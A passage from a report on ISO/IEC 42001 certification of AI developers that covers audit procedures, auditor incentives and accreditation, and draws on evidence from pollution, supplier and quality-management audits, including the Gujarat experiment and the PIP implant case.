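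LRQA's definition includes public commitments, which could matter for a frontier developer. If the company has publicly promised to hold back any model above a certain risk level, and auditors find within the scope that executives released one anyway, the auditors would have a strong case for a major nonconformity.

Auditors must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. They can write that the product team completed six risk assessments after launch, but not that this happened because the chief executive rewards speed. The client analyses the cause, and the certification body decides whether to accept the analysis. The rule keeps auditors from acting as consultants, but it also lets executives who caused a problem supervise the search for its cause. Those executives are more comfortable with a report that attributes the problem to "insufficient training" than with one that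 attributes it to their own decisions.

### The decision

The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, and other people at the certification body decide. Before granting it, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and addressed its causes. If it cannot verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

A developer can be certified despite a minor nonconformity if it has an acceptable plan to correct the problem. For example, it can receive its certificate while some staff still do not know the AI policy, provided that it has a credible plan to inform them. A new certificate therefore does not mean that the auditors found no nonconformities.

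The people who decide on certification work mainly from the audit report and the client's response to it. The report must summarize evidence on internal audit and management review, which gives them some information about top management, but it need not separately assess leadership or culture. The person who makes the final decision can have fairly general knowledge, as long as someone else with the technical qualifications has reviewed the report. The decision-makers may therefore learn nothing about the executives beyond a vague paragraph about committed leaders, unless the reviewer sends questions back to the auditors.

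### Yearly surveillance

The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, except in recertification years. The first is due within 12 months of the certification decision. LRQA normally visits every six months.

Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system. Each one must cover the organisation's internal audits, management review, earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards objectives and any changes. Auditors look at leadership mainly through the management review. Competence and awareness are not required items, so although auditors must cover representative areas over time, they could leave staff interviews on awareness out of a particular year's visit and still follow the rules.

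Between visits, the company must tell the certification body without delay about any change that may affect its ability to meet the standard, such as a change in key managerial, decision-making or technical staff. For example, if a developer's head of safety and half its testing team resigned, the developer should report this immediately rather than wait for the next annual visit. The certification body could respond with a special audit, as it can when it receives complaints. Special audits may take place at short notice or unannounced, which gives the company little time to prepare.

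A major nonconformity during surveillance puts the certificate at risk. LRQA normally returns within three months and treats this as the first phase of its process for suspension and withdrawal. A certification body must suspend a client's certification if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow audits at the required frequency. The certification is invalid during the suspension.

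### Recertification in the third year

Before the certificate expires, the auditors examine the whole system again, including whether it meets the requirements on competence and awareness. They review the surveillance reports from the cycle and may repeat stage 1 if the company, its management system or the law has changed significantly. LRQA's auditors also discuss strategy, competition and longer-term plans with senior managers.

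The recertification audit must cover "demonstrated commitment" to keeping the system effective and improving it. By then, there should be three years of budgets, minutes and release decisions. The auditors can check whether the testing budget grew along with the models, whether the same awareness problem came back every year, and whether the changes the chief executive promised took place. An executive has far less control over this record, which many people helped to create, than over an interview they can prepare for in a day.

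The company must correct any major nonconformity, and the auditors must verify the correction, before the old certificate expires. Otherwise the certificate lapses, though the certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After six months, the company needs at least a new stage 2 audit. On the usual cycle, AWS's first renewal is due around November 2027, shortly before Anthropic's. Those audits should be the first full examinations of either company's system since ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

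## Who checks the auditors and who pays them

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses its certification body and pays it an agreed fee. If the auditors are strict, the company can hire a different firm for the next certification cycle. ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes client fees as a potential threat to impartiality.

The threat is greatest where auditors have to use judgment. Many findings could be graded either major or minor, and an auditor who wants to keep the client can choose minor every time without writing anything false. The same auditor can hardly overlook a management review that never took place. Famous clients add to the pressure, because their names may help a certification body win business worth far more than the audit fees. Schellman, for example, has certified Anthropic, IBM and parts of Oracle.

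### Rules that limit the conflict

The rules leave the payment arrangement in place but are meant to limit its effects. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling management-system consultancy to anyone. Clause 5.2.2 of ISO/IEC 42006, quoted in NABCB's checklist, also bars them from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

| What the certification body might do | Allowed? |
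|---|---|
| Teach a public course with generic material | Yes |
| Visit before the audit to settle its scope and check readiness | Yes, if that is the only purpose |
| Point out an opportunity for improvement during the audit | Yes, without recommending a specific solution |
| Draft the client's AI policy | No |
| Recommend a particular tool for testing models | No |
| Carry out the client's internal audit | No, even under another name such as "assessment" |

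People who have advised a client should normally wait two years before taking part in its audit. A certification body must not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant, and it must treat commissions for client referrals as a possible threat to impartiality. It must also examine its own finances and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its work.

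ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification firms to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. A firm that certifies a developer with billions in revenue therefore needs far more cover than one that certifies small software companies, so its insurer has a reason to care how it audits.

These rules have gaps. The clauses on impartiality don't limit how many years the same auditor can return to the same client. Someone other than the auditors must decide whether to grant or renew a certificate, but after a yearly surveillance audit, the certification body can keep the certificate in force on the team leader's conclusion alone. A second person must review the case only if the leader reports a major nonconformity or another problem that could lead to suspension, so a lenient leader can avoid that review by not reporting the problem.

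### Complaints and withdrawal

Anyone can complain to a certification body about a company it has certified. If a former engineer reports that a developer's risk assessments are fictional, the certification body has to consider whether the management system is effective. It must keep details about the engineer and the subject of the complaint confidential, and whoever decides on the complaint must have had no previous involvement in the matter. The certification body then agrees with the developer and the engineer whether to publish anything, so the developer's customers might never hear about a valid complaint. If the engineer thinks the certification body ignored the evidence, they can take the matter to its accreditation body.

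Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client has not solved the problem by its deadline, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. Reducing the scope can be a mild penalty, because a developer whose research division persistently fails the requirements could have that division removed from the certificate and still advertise a certified management system for its chatbot.

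### How accreditation for the AI standard began

Accreditation bodies oversee certification bodies, and they had to create new programmes for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB opened its programme in the United States in January 2024, a month after the standard came out, and ANSI later reported that 15 certification bodies had applied. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that Schellman was the first certification body ANAB accredited. ANAB's requirements now include ISO/IEC 42006.

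Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, started with a pilot. In September 2025, seven certification bodies, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to completing it, and 12 more were working on their applications. UKAS assessors were observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In these witnessed audits, an assessor sits in while the certification body's auditors question a real client. Watching auditors work is a much better test of their competence than reading their diplomas, but they know they are being watched, so it shows how well they can audit rather than how they usually do.

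BSI received UKAS's first accreditation for this standard through the pilot. The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, also accredited BSI, according to a company release carried by ITWeb on 25 November 2025 (*BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*). ANAB accredited BSI in March 2026, and BSI (2026) announced that no other certification body had all three accreditations. UKAS has since closed the pilot and now handles applications routinely, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Sartoretto (2025) reported in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that MHM Advisory received the first accreditation in Canada.

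A certification body can choose who accredits it, as BSI's three accreditations show, and it pays for the service. ANAB, for example, lists ISO/IEC 42001 in its fee schedule. Accreditation bodies therefore have the same conflict of interest as the certification bodies they check, though in a milder form, since many are non-profit or have a government mandate, and EU law allows only one per member state.

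Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another and recognize each other's work under an international arrangement. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run this arrangement for management systems, but it ceased operations on 1 January 2026. A notice on IAF's *ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group (APG)* page refers readers to its replacement, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. The new organization is the place to check whether a foreign accreditation body is part of the arrangement, because IAF keeps its old website only as an archive.

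### What an unaccredited certificate is worth

A certificate without accreditation rests only on the judgment of the firm that issued it. Nobody outside has checked that the firm followed ISO/IEC 42006, gave the audit enough time or kept its consultants away from its auditors, and most buyers can't check this themselves. The firm's judgment may still be sound. A specialist consultancy with excellent engineers could examine a model developer more thoroughly than an accredited firm whose auditor has one year of AI experience.

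Readers can find out whether a certificate is accredited by looking up the certification body on the accreditation body's website and checking that its accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS lists accredited organizations by category. Readers should also check the accreditation body itself, since anyone can set up a company with "accreditation" in its name.

Some warning signs are visible without checking a register. One is a firm that offers both to write a client's documents and to certify the client, which no accredited certification body can do. Another is a promise that the client will pass. If a recent certificate lacks both the version of the statement of applicability and the disclaimer about product labels, the issuer probably isn't following ISO/IEC 42006.

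An audit's price and speed also help show whether it is thorough. If the audit-time rules require 17.5 audit days and a firm offers the whole audit for the price of three, it either expects to lose money or does not intend to do the work. Researchers found the same pattern among pollution auditors in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A court there had ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

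The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. Yet a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

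The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Four things changed for the first group:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
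- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the audit reports in both groups. Auditors had reported 93% of the old-system plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors had placed 73% of these plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

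The new system cut that false reporting by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the central fund paid them, so it's unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

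Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, they emitted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme cases. Accurate reports mattered because the regulator was ready to act on them, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

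The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomized its timing.

The auditors in Gujarat measured physical quantities that a second team could measure again. In AI certification, a second team could not repeat an interview with a chief executive two weeks later and expect the same answers, but it could draw 15 new names from the staff list, ask those people about the AI policy and compare the results with the first team's. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires such a repeat, so an auditor who reports that staff are well informed is unlikely to be contradicted.

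The results also don't suggest that 29% of ISO/IEC 42001 findings are false. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read, while accredited certification bodies work under closer supervision and have more to lose. But Gujarat's rotation rule and threat of disqualification achieved little while nobody checked the readings, and that lesson does apply to certification.

### Payment, familiarity and training

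The effect of payment looks much smaller in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of a large professional audit firm. It covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories don't explain the results.

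The average audit found 6.5 violations. These are the main influences on that number.

| Circumstance | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more in-house course | About 0.14 more per audit |
| The longest-serving auditor has more years at the firm | More, but each extra year adds less |
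| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| The team is mixed or all-female, instead of all-male | 7% or 6% more |

The study was observational, and nobody repeated the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. The 8% difference measures only how much reports varied with the payer, not how much every team missed. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified it to a respected labour standard. Some workers died behind locked exits, which the standard prohibits.

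Still, the table is useful to a company or customer that cares about the quality of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Training in auditing made a difference where university degrees did not, so it is reasonable to ask what training the auditors have had beyond the 24 hours that ISO/IEC 42006 requires. The result on returning auditors is harder to apply. An auditor who knows a developer's system can check whether a promise in one year's minutes was kept by the next, but may also stop looking in places that were fine last time. Changing one member of the team each year would keep some knowledge of the system while bringing in someone who hasn't audited it before.

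In a second study of supplier audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) looked at whether working conditions improved afterwards. Conditions improved more when the auditors were highly trained, especially when the programme also signalled a cooperative approach. Suppliers also improved more when they ran a greater risk of public exposure, an incentive that confidential audit reports largely remove.

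### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required PIP to have its quality system approved by a notified body, a private firm with government authorization. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, for this in 1997.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The patient in that case argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. French government inspectors discovered it in March 2010. By then, hundreds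 of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

A court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013, and an appeal court upheld the sentence. French and German courts disagreed about whether the certifier was also liable, and that question took much longer to settle.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable to distributors and patients |
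| July 2015 | Court of appeal, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine records, but a duty to act on signs of a problem |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Rejected the claim of the patient in the *Schmitt* case |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France | Overturned the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
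| February 2020 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients; sent an insurer's claim back to a lower court |
| May 2021 | Court of appeal, Paris | Negligent and liable to patients |

PIP did deceive TÜV Rheinland, as the auditor has maintained. But an audit offers little protection against a dishonest client if the client can defeat it by moving some containers before an announced visit. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

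Certification bodies for AI management systems do not have to make routine surprise visits, and they have no product to test. But they can check the official account against business records, which the auditors at PIP did not do. If a developer claims it spent three weeks testing a model, its bills for computing time should show it.

### Accusations of fabricated evidence in 2026

Much of the evidence in a technology audit now comes from software that collects records and drafts policies for the client. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up Delve, which sells such software, of faking evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without real checks. Delve had told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. It promised to get companies through compliance work in days instead of weeks or months.

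The accusations concern ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, and SOC 2, a type of report in which accountants assess a company's security controls, not ISO/IEC 42001. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats them as unproven. Delve replied that its reports resemble one another because they use templates, and that independent auditors give the final opinions.

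A policy copied from a template can meet clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 if it suits the company. The problem is when a company also uses templates to record events that never happened, such as a management review that nobody attended. Interviews with the people named in the minutes should expose this. A certification body also sees many clients' documents, so it is well placed to notice when several companies list the same risks in the same order.

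IANS points out that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications. A developer that buys a quick certificate in good faith could have to explain to customers why its evidence describes another company.

### The certifiers' reply

Certification bodies can answer that leniency is bad business, because thousands of clients pay for their reputation and one scandal could cost them far more than one lost contract. Suppose a client is worth $200,000 in future fees, and a certification body would lose $20 million if outsiders discovered that it had ignored a serious failure. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. With numbers like these, even occasional checks should deter a sensible firm from being lenient.

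The calculation depends on the chance of exposure, however, and confidentiality keeps that chance low. Customers don't see the audit report, and a weak safety culture may do no visible harm for years. The client's account manager also has different incentives from the firm, because losing a famous client hurts this year's results, while a scandal may come after the manager has left. TÜV Rheinland also had a reputation to protect, and it survived its scandal.

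Accreditation makes discovery more likely. An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its approval, which would hurt a certification body far more than losing any one client. This gives an accredited certificate an advantage over an unaccredited one, but assessors see only a few audits, and the certification body knows which ones. An accreditation body would come closer to the Gujarat back-checks if it sent its own team, unannounced, to re-interview staff at a random sample of certified companies.

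The third answer is that auditors return every year, so a company has to keep up any deception and a lenient auditor risks embarrassment when a colleague takes over. Yearly visits do make it harder to invent a management system from nothing, but PIP kept up its deception through eight visits in ten years. Repeat visits help most when the next auditor is a different person, arrives with little warning and looks at something new. A developer that wants a credible certificate can ask for all three.

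## What certification has changed in quality management

Nobody can yet measure how ISO/IEC 42001 has affected certified companies, because the oldest certificates are about two years old and no one has compared their holders with similar companies. But ISO 9001, the quality management standard, dates back to 1987, and researchers have tracked certified firms' sales, profits, wages and accidents and interviewed their employees.

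The best-known of these studies cover firms certified before 2015, when ISO 9001 adopted the common text that ISO/IEC 42001 also uses. The older editions already required a quality policy, management reviews and training, and private certification bodies audited firms for a fee. The studies are therefore better evidence about this kind of certification in general than about the exact wording of today's clauses.

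### Why certified firms look better than others

Firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do are different from the start. They tend to be larger, and they may have more cash, more foreign customers or better managers. Because of this selection bias, certified firms may grow faster even if the certificate has no effect.

Suppose a researcher compares annual sales growth in three groups of firms. The figures are invented.

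| Group | Growth before | Growth after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that obtained a certificate | 7% | 9% | +2 points |
| All firms without one | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Firms without one that were similar beforehand | 6% | 7% | +1 point |

After certification, the certified firms lead all the others by 6 percentage points, but most of that lead existed before any firm was certified. Matching, which pairs each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past growth, reduces the lead to 2 points. A before-and-after comparison then subtracts the 1 point by which the certified firms already led their matches, leaving 1 point.

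Even a matched comparison can be wrong, because researchers can match firms only on what they can measure. A new chief executive might order the certification project and, in the same month, replace the worst machines and the worst supplier. The firm would improve while its match did not, and researchers would credit the certificate with what the chief executive did. The unmeasured factor in this example is leadership, which is what a reader of an AI certificate wants to learn about.

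That reader may not mind if better-led companies are more likely to seek certification. If only well-led companies sought certificates, a certificate would be good evidence of leadership even if the audit changed nothing. But a regulator that wanted to require certificates of every company would need to know that certification itself causes the improvement, because the requirement would also cover badly led companies.

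Dick reviewed studies of ISO 9001 and business performance with this problem in mind, and set out four ways certified firms could come to have better results. The only benefit Dick could safely attribute to certification itself was lower waste. This finding is plausible because scrap and rework happen inside the factory, where written procedures apply directly, whereas profits also depend on prices, competitors and luck.

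### Survival, growth and injuries in California

Among large studies, *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) deals with selection most carefully. It compares nearly 1,000 companies in California. Levine and Toffel estimated how likely each firm was to adopt ISO 9001, given its characteristics, and paired adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt it. Firms adopted the standard in only about 6 of every 1,000 yearly observations in the data used for these estimates, so there were many possible matches. They matched 471 pairs and tested how similar the adopters and non-adopters had been before certification.

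The adopters went out of business far less often than the firms they were matched with. Among surviving firms, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings per employee. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The survival result is the most striking of these, and also the one where selection is hardest to rule out. An owner who expects to lose the main customer is unlikely to start a certification project, and that expectation does not show up in past sales. Some of the firms without certificates may already have been in trouble that only their owners could see.

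The growth results are biased in the other direction. More of the uncertified firms failed, so those left for comparison were probably the stronger ones. The adopters still outgrew them, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole advantage as chance or a poor match. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, which could be better production, the certificate's appeal to customers, or both.

For a reader concerned with severe risk, the findings on injuries matter more than those on sales. ISO 9001 does not set requirements for workplace safety, so even a slight fall in injury rates is a welcome side effect. But a few serious accidents usually account for much of what a firm pays for injuries. A lower injury rate at the same total cost is therefore consistent with a firm preventing some cuts and bruises but having as many serious accidents as before. Other explanations, such as higher medical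 prices or wages, are possible, and the study was not designed to distinguish between them.

### What newer studies add

Later researchers have not agreed on the effects of certification. Ayyadi and Oulhadj reviewed 94 studies of ISO 9001 in industrial firms, covering 2000 to 2023, and found that the results depend on why a firm seeks certification and how its people regard the system. Prasetya (2024), writing on how organizations put the standard into practice, begins by observing that some do not benefit at all. Older meta-analyses by Başak Manders, which combined the results of many earlier studies, were more favourable. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, Manders found operational improvements and market advantages, though the size of these gains varied with a company's location, sector, number of years certified and own size.

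A review can't remove selection bias from the studies it collects. If 60 of 94 studies compared certified firms with weaker ones, their average would contain the same error despite the larger sample.

Medić (2026), in *Implementation of ISO Standards*, linked survey answers from 481 Serbian manufacturers of food, rubber and plastics, metal products, electronics or machinery to their financial statements for 2022 to 2024. Medić compared certified with uncertified firms and adjusted for differences between them, partly by giving more weight to firms that resembled those in the other group. Certification was widespread, though its rate differed between small and large firms, and its relationship with performance remained uncertain. Certification may bring little advantage when many competitors also have it, but a survey from a single year cannot show whether that is the reason.

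Saadouni, El-Mjidi and colleagues (2026) followed 19 continuously certified companies on the Casablanca stock exchange between 2015 and 2024 and compared them with a matched group. Profitability rose modestly the longer a company had been certified, but repeated recertification brought no cumulative gain of its own. The benefit also depended strongly on a company's liquidity.

The sample is small, with 19 firms and 88 yearly observations, and it excludes any company that gave up its certificate. Still, the recertification finding is relevant to anyone who places hope in the third-year audit of an AI developer. Auditors have the best record to examine at that audit, but renewal by itself doesn't seem to have helped the companies in the sample improve.

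### The certificate as a signal to buyers

A firm can gain customers through certification without improving its operations. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, tested this with eleven years of data on US manufacturing facilities. Facilities grew faster after certification, and operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers.

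Buyers can reasonably rely on a certificate as a signal if it costs a bad supplier more to get. Suppose a certificate would bring any supplier an extra $80,000 in profit. An orderly supplier spends $40,000 to get one, while a disorderly supplier would first have to spend $120,000 putting its factory in order. Only the orderly supplier will apply, so buyers can tell the two apart without visiting either. If a consultant then offers ready-made documents that get the disorderly supplier through for $50,000, both will apply, and buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

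Terlaak and King found the largest effect where customers can see little of how a company works, and a frontier developer's customers can see hardly anything of how it tests a model or decides to release it. A certificate could therefore be commercially valuable to the developer whether or not its internal practices improve. The cost is unlikely to deter a careless company. At an assumed $5,000 a day, the 28 audit days estimated earlier for a large developer would come to $140,000. Preparing for the audit costs more, but a company with billions in revenue can easily afford both. The certificate can therefore distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if auditors refuse to certify the careless ones.

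### Symbolic adoption

Some certified firms work largely as they did before. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, as opposed to substantive adoption, in which people use the standard in their ordinary work. Most firms probably fall in between. For example, a factory might follow its customer complaints procedure every day but consult its training procedure only once a year.

In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that certified firms in China chose their level of compliance strategically. Their choice depended on whether customers cared about the standard, whether customers monitored their suppliers, and whether suppliers expected customers to punish poor compliance.

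This means that the customer was doing part of the auditor's job. A supplier has a reason to follow its procedures between audits if its buyer visits the factory and may cancel the next order. If the buyer only wants a copy of the certificate, the supplier can do just enough to pass the audit. All the firms in the comparison were certified, so auditors had passed both kinds of supplier.

Internal circumstances, as well as outside pressure, can lead firms to adopt a standard symbolically. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises* draws on 65 long interviews with general managers, middle managers and employees at eight Spanish firms that had used the standard for years. It found that the firms' symbolic adoption tended to stem from internal circumstances, whereas most earlier theory had blamed pressure from customers and competitors. Eight firms are too few to show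 how common this is. But the study suggests that a demanding customer may not be enough to make a firm put the standard into practice, because managers who lack the time and people to run a system can end up with one on paper without intending to deceive anyone.

At an AI developer, the two explanations call for different remedies. If executives think customers look only at the certificate, customers can change that belief by asking for minutes, test results or interviews. If the testing team is too small to follow the procedure, those requests will produce more paperwork for the same few people. An auditor who finds risk assessments completed after launch should therefore look at staffing before concluding that the company doesn't care about them.

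### What employees say away from the office

In *ISO 9000*, Boiral (2003) studied how the people who have to run a quality system see it. Much of what managers and consultants say about the standard is promotional, because there is money in certification. Boiral therefore met employees and managers outside their workplaces, where they did not have to defend the company's certificate.

Their reactions fell into three broad types. Enthusiasts believed in the system and used it. Dissidents openly rejected it as bureaucracy. Those whom Boiral called ceremonial integrators outwardly went along with the system but had little belief that it improved quality.

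Ceremonial integrators, who comply for the sake of appearances, are hard for auditors to identify. A dissident may tell an auditor that the procedures are useless, and an enthusiast can usually show how they work, but a ceremonial integrator knows the policy, has signed the right forms and will give the right answers. Certification interviews take place at work, often with a company guide nearby, a setting that Boiral avoided. Auditors could hold a few interviews elsewhere, or by video from the employee's home, without a guide and at little cost.

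Boiral's later *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012) compared certificates with school degrees. Companies behaved like students who want the diploma more than the knowledge. They put off the work, crammed in the weeks before an audit, and wrote documents that only the auditor would read.

Students who cram do learn something, and a company that tidies up its risk assessments once a year at least has them in order for a while afterwards. A degree is also still informative when some graduates were lazy. But the comparison is limited, because employers can usually find out within months whether a new engineer can do the job, while few customers will ever see a supplier's management system that closely.

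The dates of record updates can also reveal cramming before an audit. If a company updates its records evenly over the year, about 8% of the updates should fall in any four weeks. An auditor who finds that 70% of them date from the four weeks before the visit has reason to suspect that the company neglected its records during the other eleven months. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a major release in the same month, which the auditor could check against the release schedule. In an AI management system, this test would work well on risk assessments and competence records, since most document software stores the editing history.

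### Leaders' motives, and whether auditors could tell

Leaders' intentions seem to help predict the results of certification. The review by Ayyadi and Oulhadj suggests that firms' reasons for seeking certification help to explain what they get from it. Christmann and Taylor's findings suggest the same, though the motive in the firms they studied came from customers. One weakness of this evidence is that researchers mostly learn about motives by asking managers, often after certification, when the outcome may affect what they remember. Managers may recall wanting better quality if the project went well, or a customer insisting on certification if it failed.

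Firms are less likely to misremember what they did after the pressure to certify ended. Thousands of companies lose or give up their ISO 9001 certificates every year, some because customers no longer ask for one, others because they expect no further benefit or have moved to a different quality system. Studies disagree on whether their performance then suffers. A company that wanted only the certificate may lose little, because its management system had little effect in the first place.

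None of this research compared auditors' judgments of executives' commitment with an independent measure, so the accuracy of those judgments is unknown. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging, because the Chinese and Spanish studies and Boiral's interviews all found symbolic adoption among firms that had been audited. The auditors may have noticed it but had no requirement to cite, or they may have recorded minor nonconformities that no outsider saw, but in either case the firms received the same certificate as any other.

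A certificate is stronger evidence of committed leadership when more companies without it fail the audit. Suppose that half of all applicants have committed leaders and that 95% of those pass. If 85% of the others also pass, only 53% of certified companies have committed leaders, compared with 50% of applicants. If auditors passed only 40% of the others, the share would rise to 70%. These pass rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to find because certification bodies have no duty to publish failed applications.

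### Fast feedback and slow feedback

Much of this experience should carry over to ISO/IEC 42001. The AI standard has similar requirements for leaders and staff, many of the same firms audit against it, and their clients have the same reasons to want the certificate quickly. Symbolic adoption has appeared in various countries and industries, including among Chinese exporters and small Spanish firms, so it will probably appear among AI developers too.

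The benefits are less certain to carry over to the management of severe risk, which mostly lacks the regular feedback that quality management gets from faulty products. A factory that makes 10,000 parts a month with a defect rate of 1% produces about 100 faulty parts every month. If a new procedure halves the rate, the number drops to about 50. Chance would rarely move it by more than 20, so managers can see within weeks that the procedure works. Managers and customers can also see when people stop following it.

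Suppose a developer's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and better management would halve that risk. The developer's chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 90% to 95%. Two companies, one twice as safe as the other, would therefore most likely have identical records after a decade, and the executives of both could attribute their record to good leadership.

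Customers can't supply the missing pressure in the way that Christmann and Taylor observed. A buyer of machine parts suffers from a faulty batch and can punish the supplier. A law firm that uses a chatbot to summarize contracts will notice bad summaries, but it can't tell that the same model could help someone attack a power station, and it would probably not be the victim. The firm may even prefer the developer that releases sooner.

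AI developers get fast feedback on some problems, such as wrong answers, outages and biased decisions that users complain about. For these, experience with ISO 9001 is a fair guide, and a certificate could well accompany modest improvements. Waste is similar in that the company itself pays for it and can measure it, and lower waste was the one benefit that Dick confidently attributed to certification.

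Researchers will have trouble repeating the California study for frontier developers, however good their data. Levine and Toffel had 471 pairs and a large pool of uncertified firms. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and several of the largest already hold certificates. Those without one differ in country, size and business model, so Anthropic and OpenAI have no uncertified counterpart that is otherwise alike.

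## What certification has changed in environmental and safety management

Environmental certification is a closer comparison for severe AI risk than quality certification, because a company can save money by leaving the danger to other people. A factory's pollution mostly harms people who never bought anything from it, while a faulty machine part is noticed by the buyer. Researchers can also check the results of environmental certification against government data. In the United States, factories that produce more than a certain amount of toxic waste have to report it every year, certified or not.

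The main environmental standard is ISO 14001, which ISO launched in 1996. An organization that adopts it must set an environmental policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, train staff and carry out internal audits. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard sets no limit on the harm an organization may cause. A certified factory must commit to obeying environmental law and run a system for doing so, but it can keep its certificate without showing that it breaks the law less often than before.

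### Compliance and pollution at US factories

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 held an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. On average, regulators listed the certified facilities as out of compliance in 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001 and the others in 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year.

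To adjust for selection bias, they used each facility's size, emissions, inspections and 1995–1996 compliance record to estimate how likely it was to seek a certificate. Facilities that had always complied and those that had never complied were the least likely to seek one. After this adjustment, certified facilities spent less time out of compliance than uncertified ones, by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

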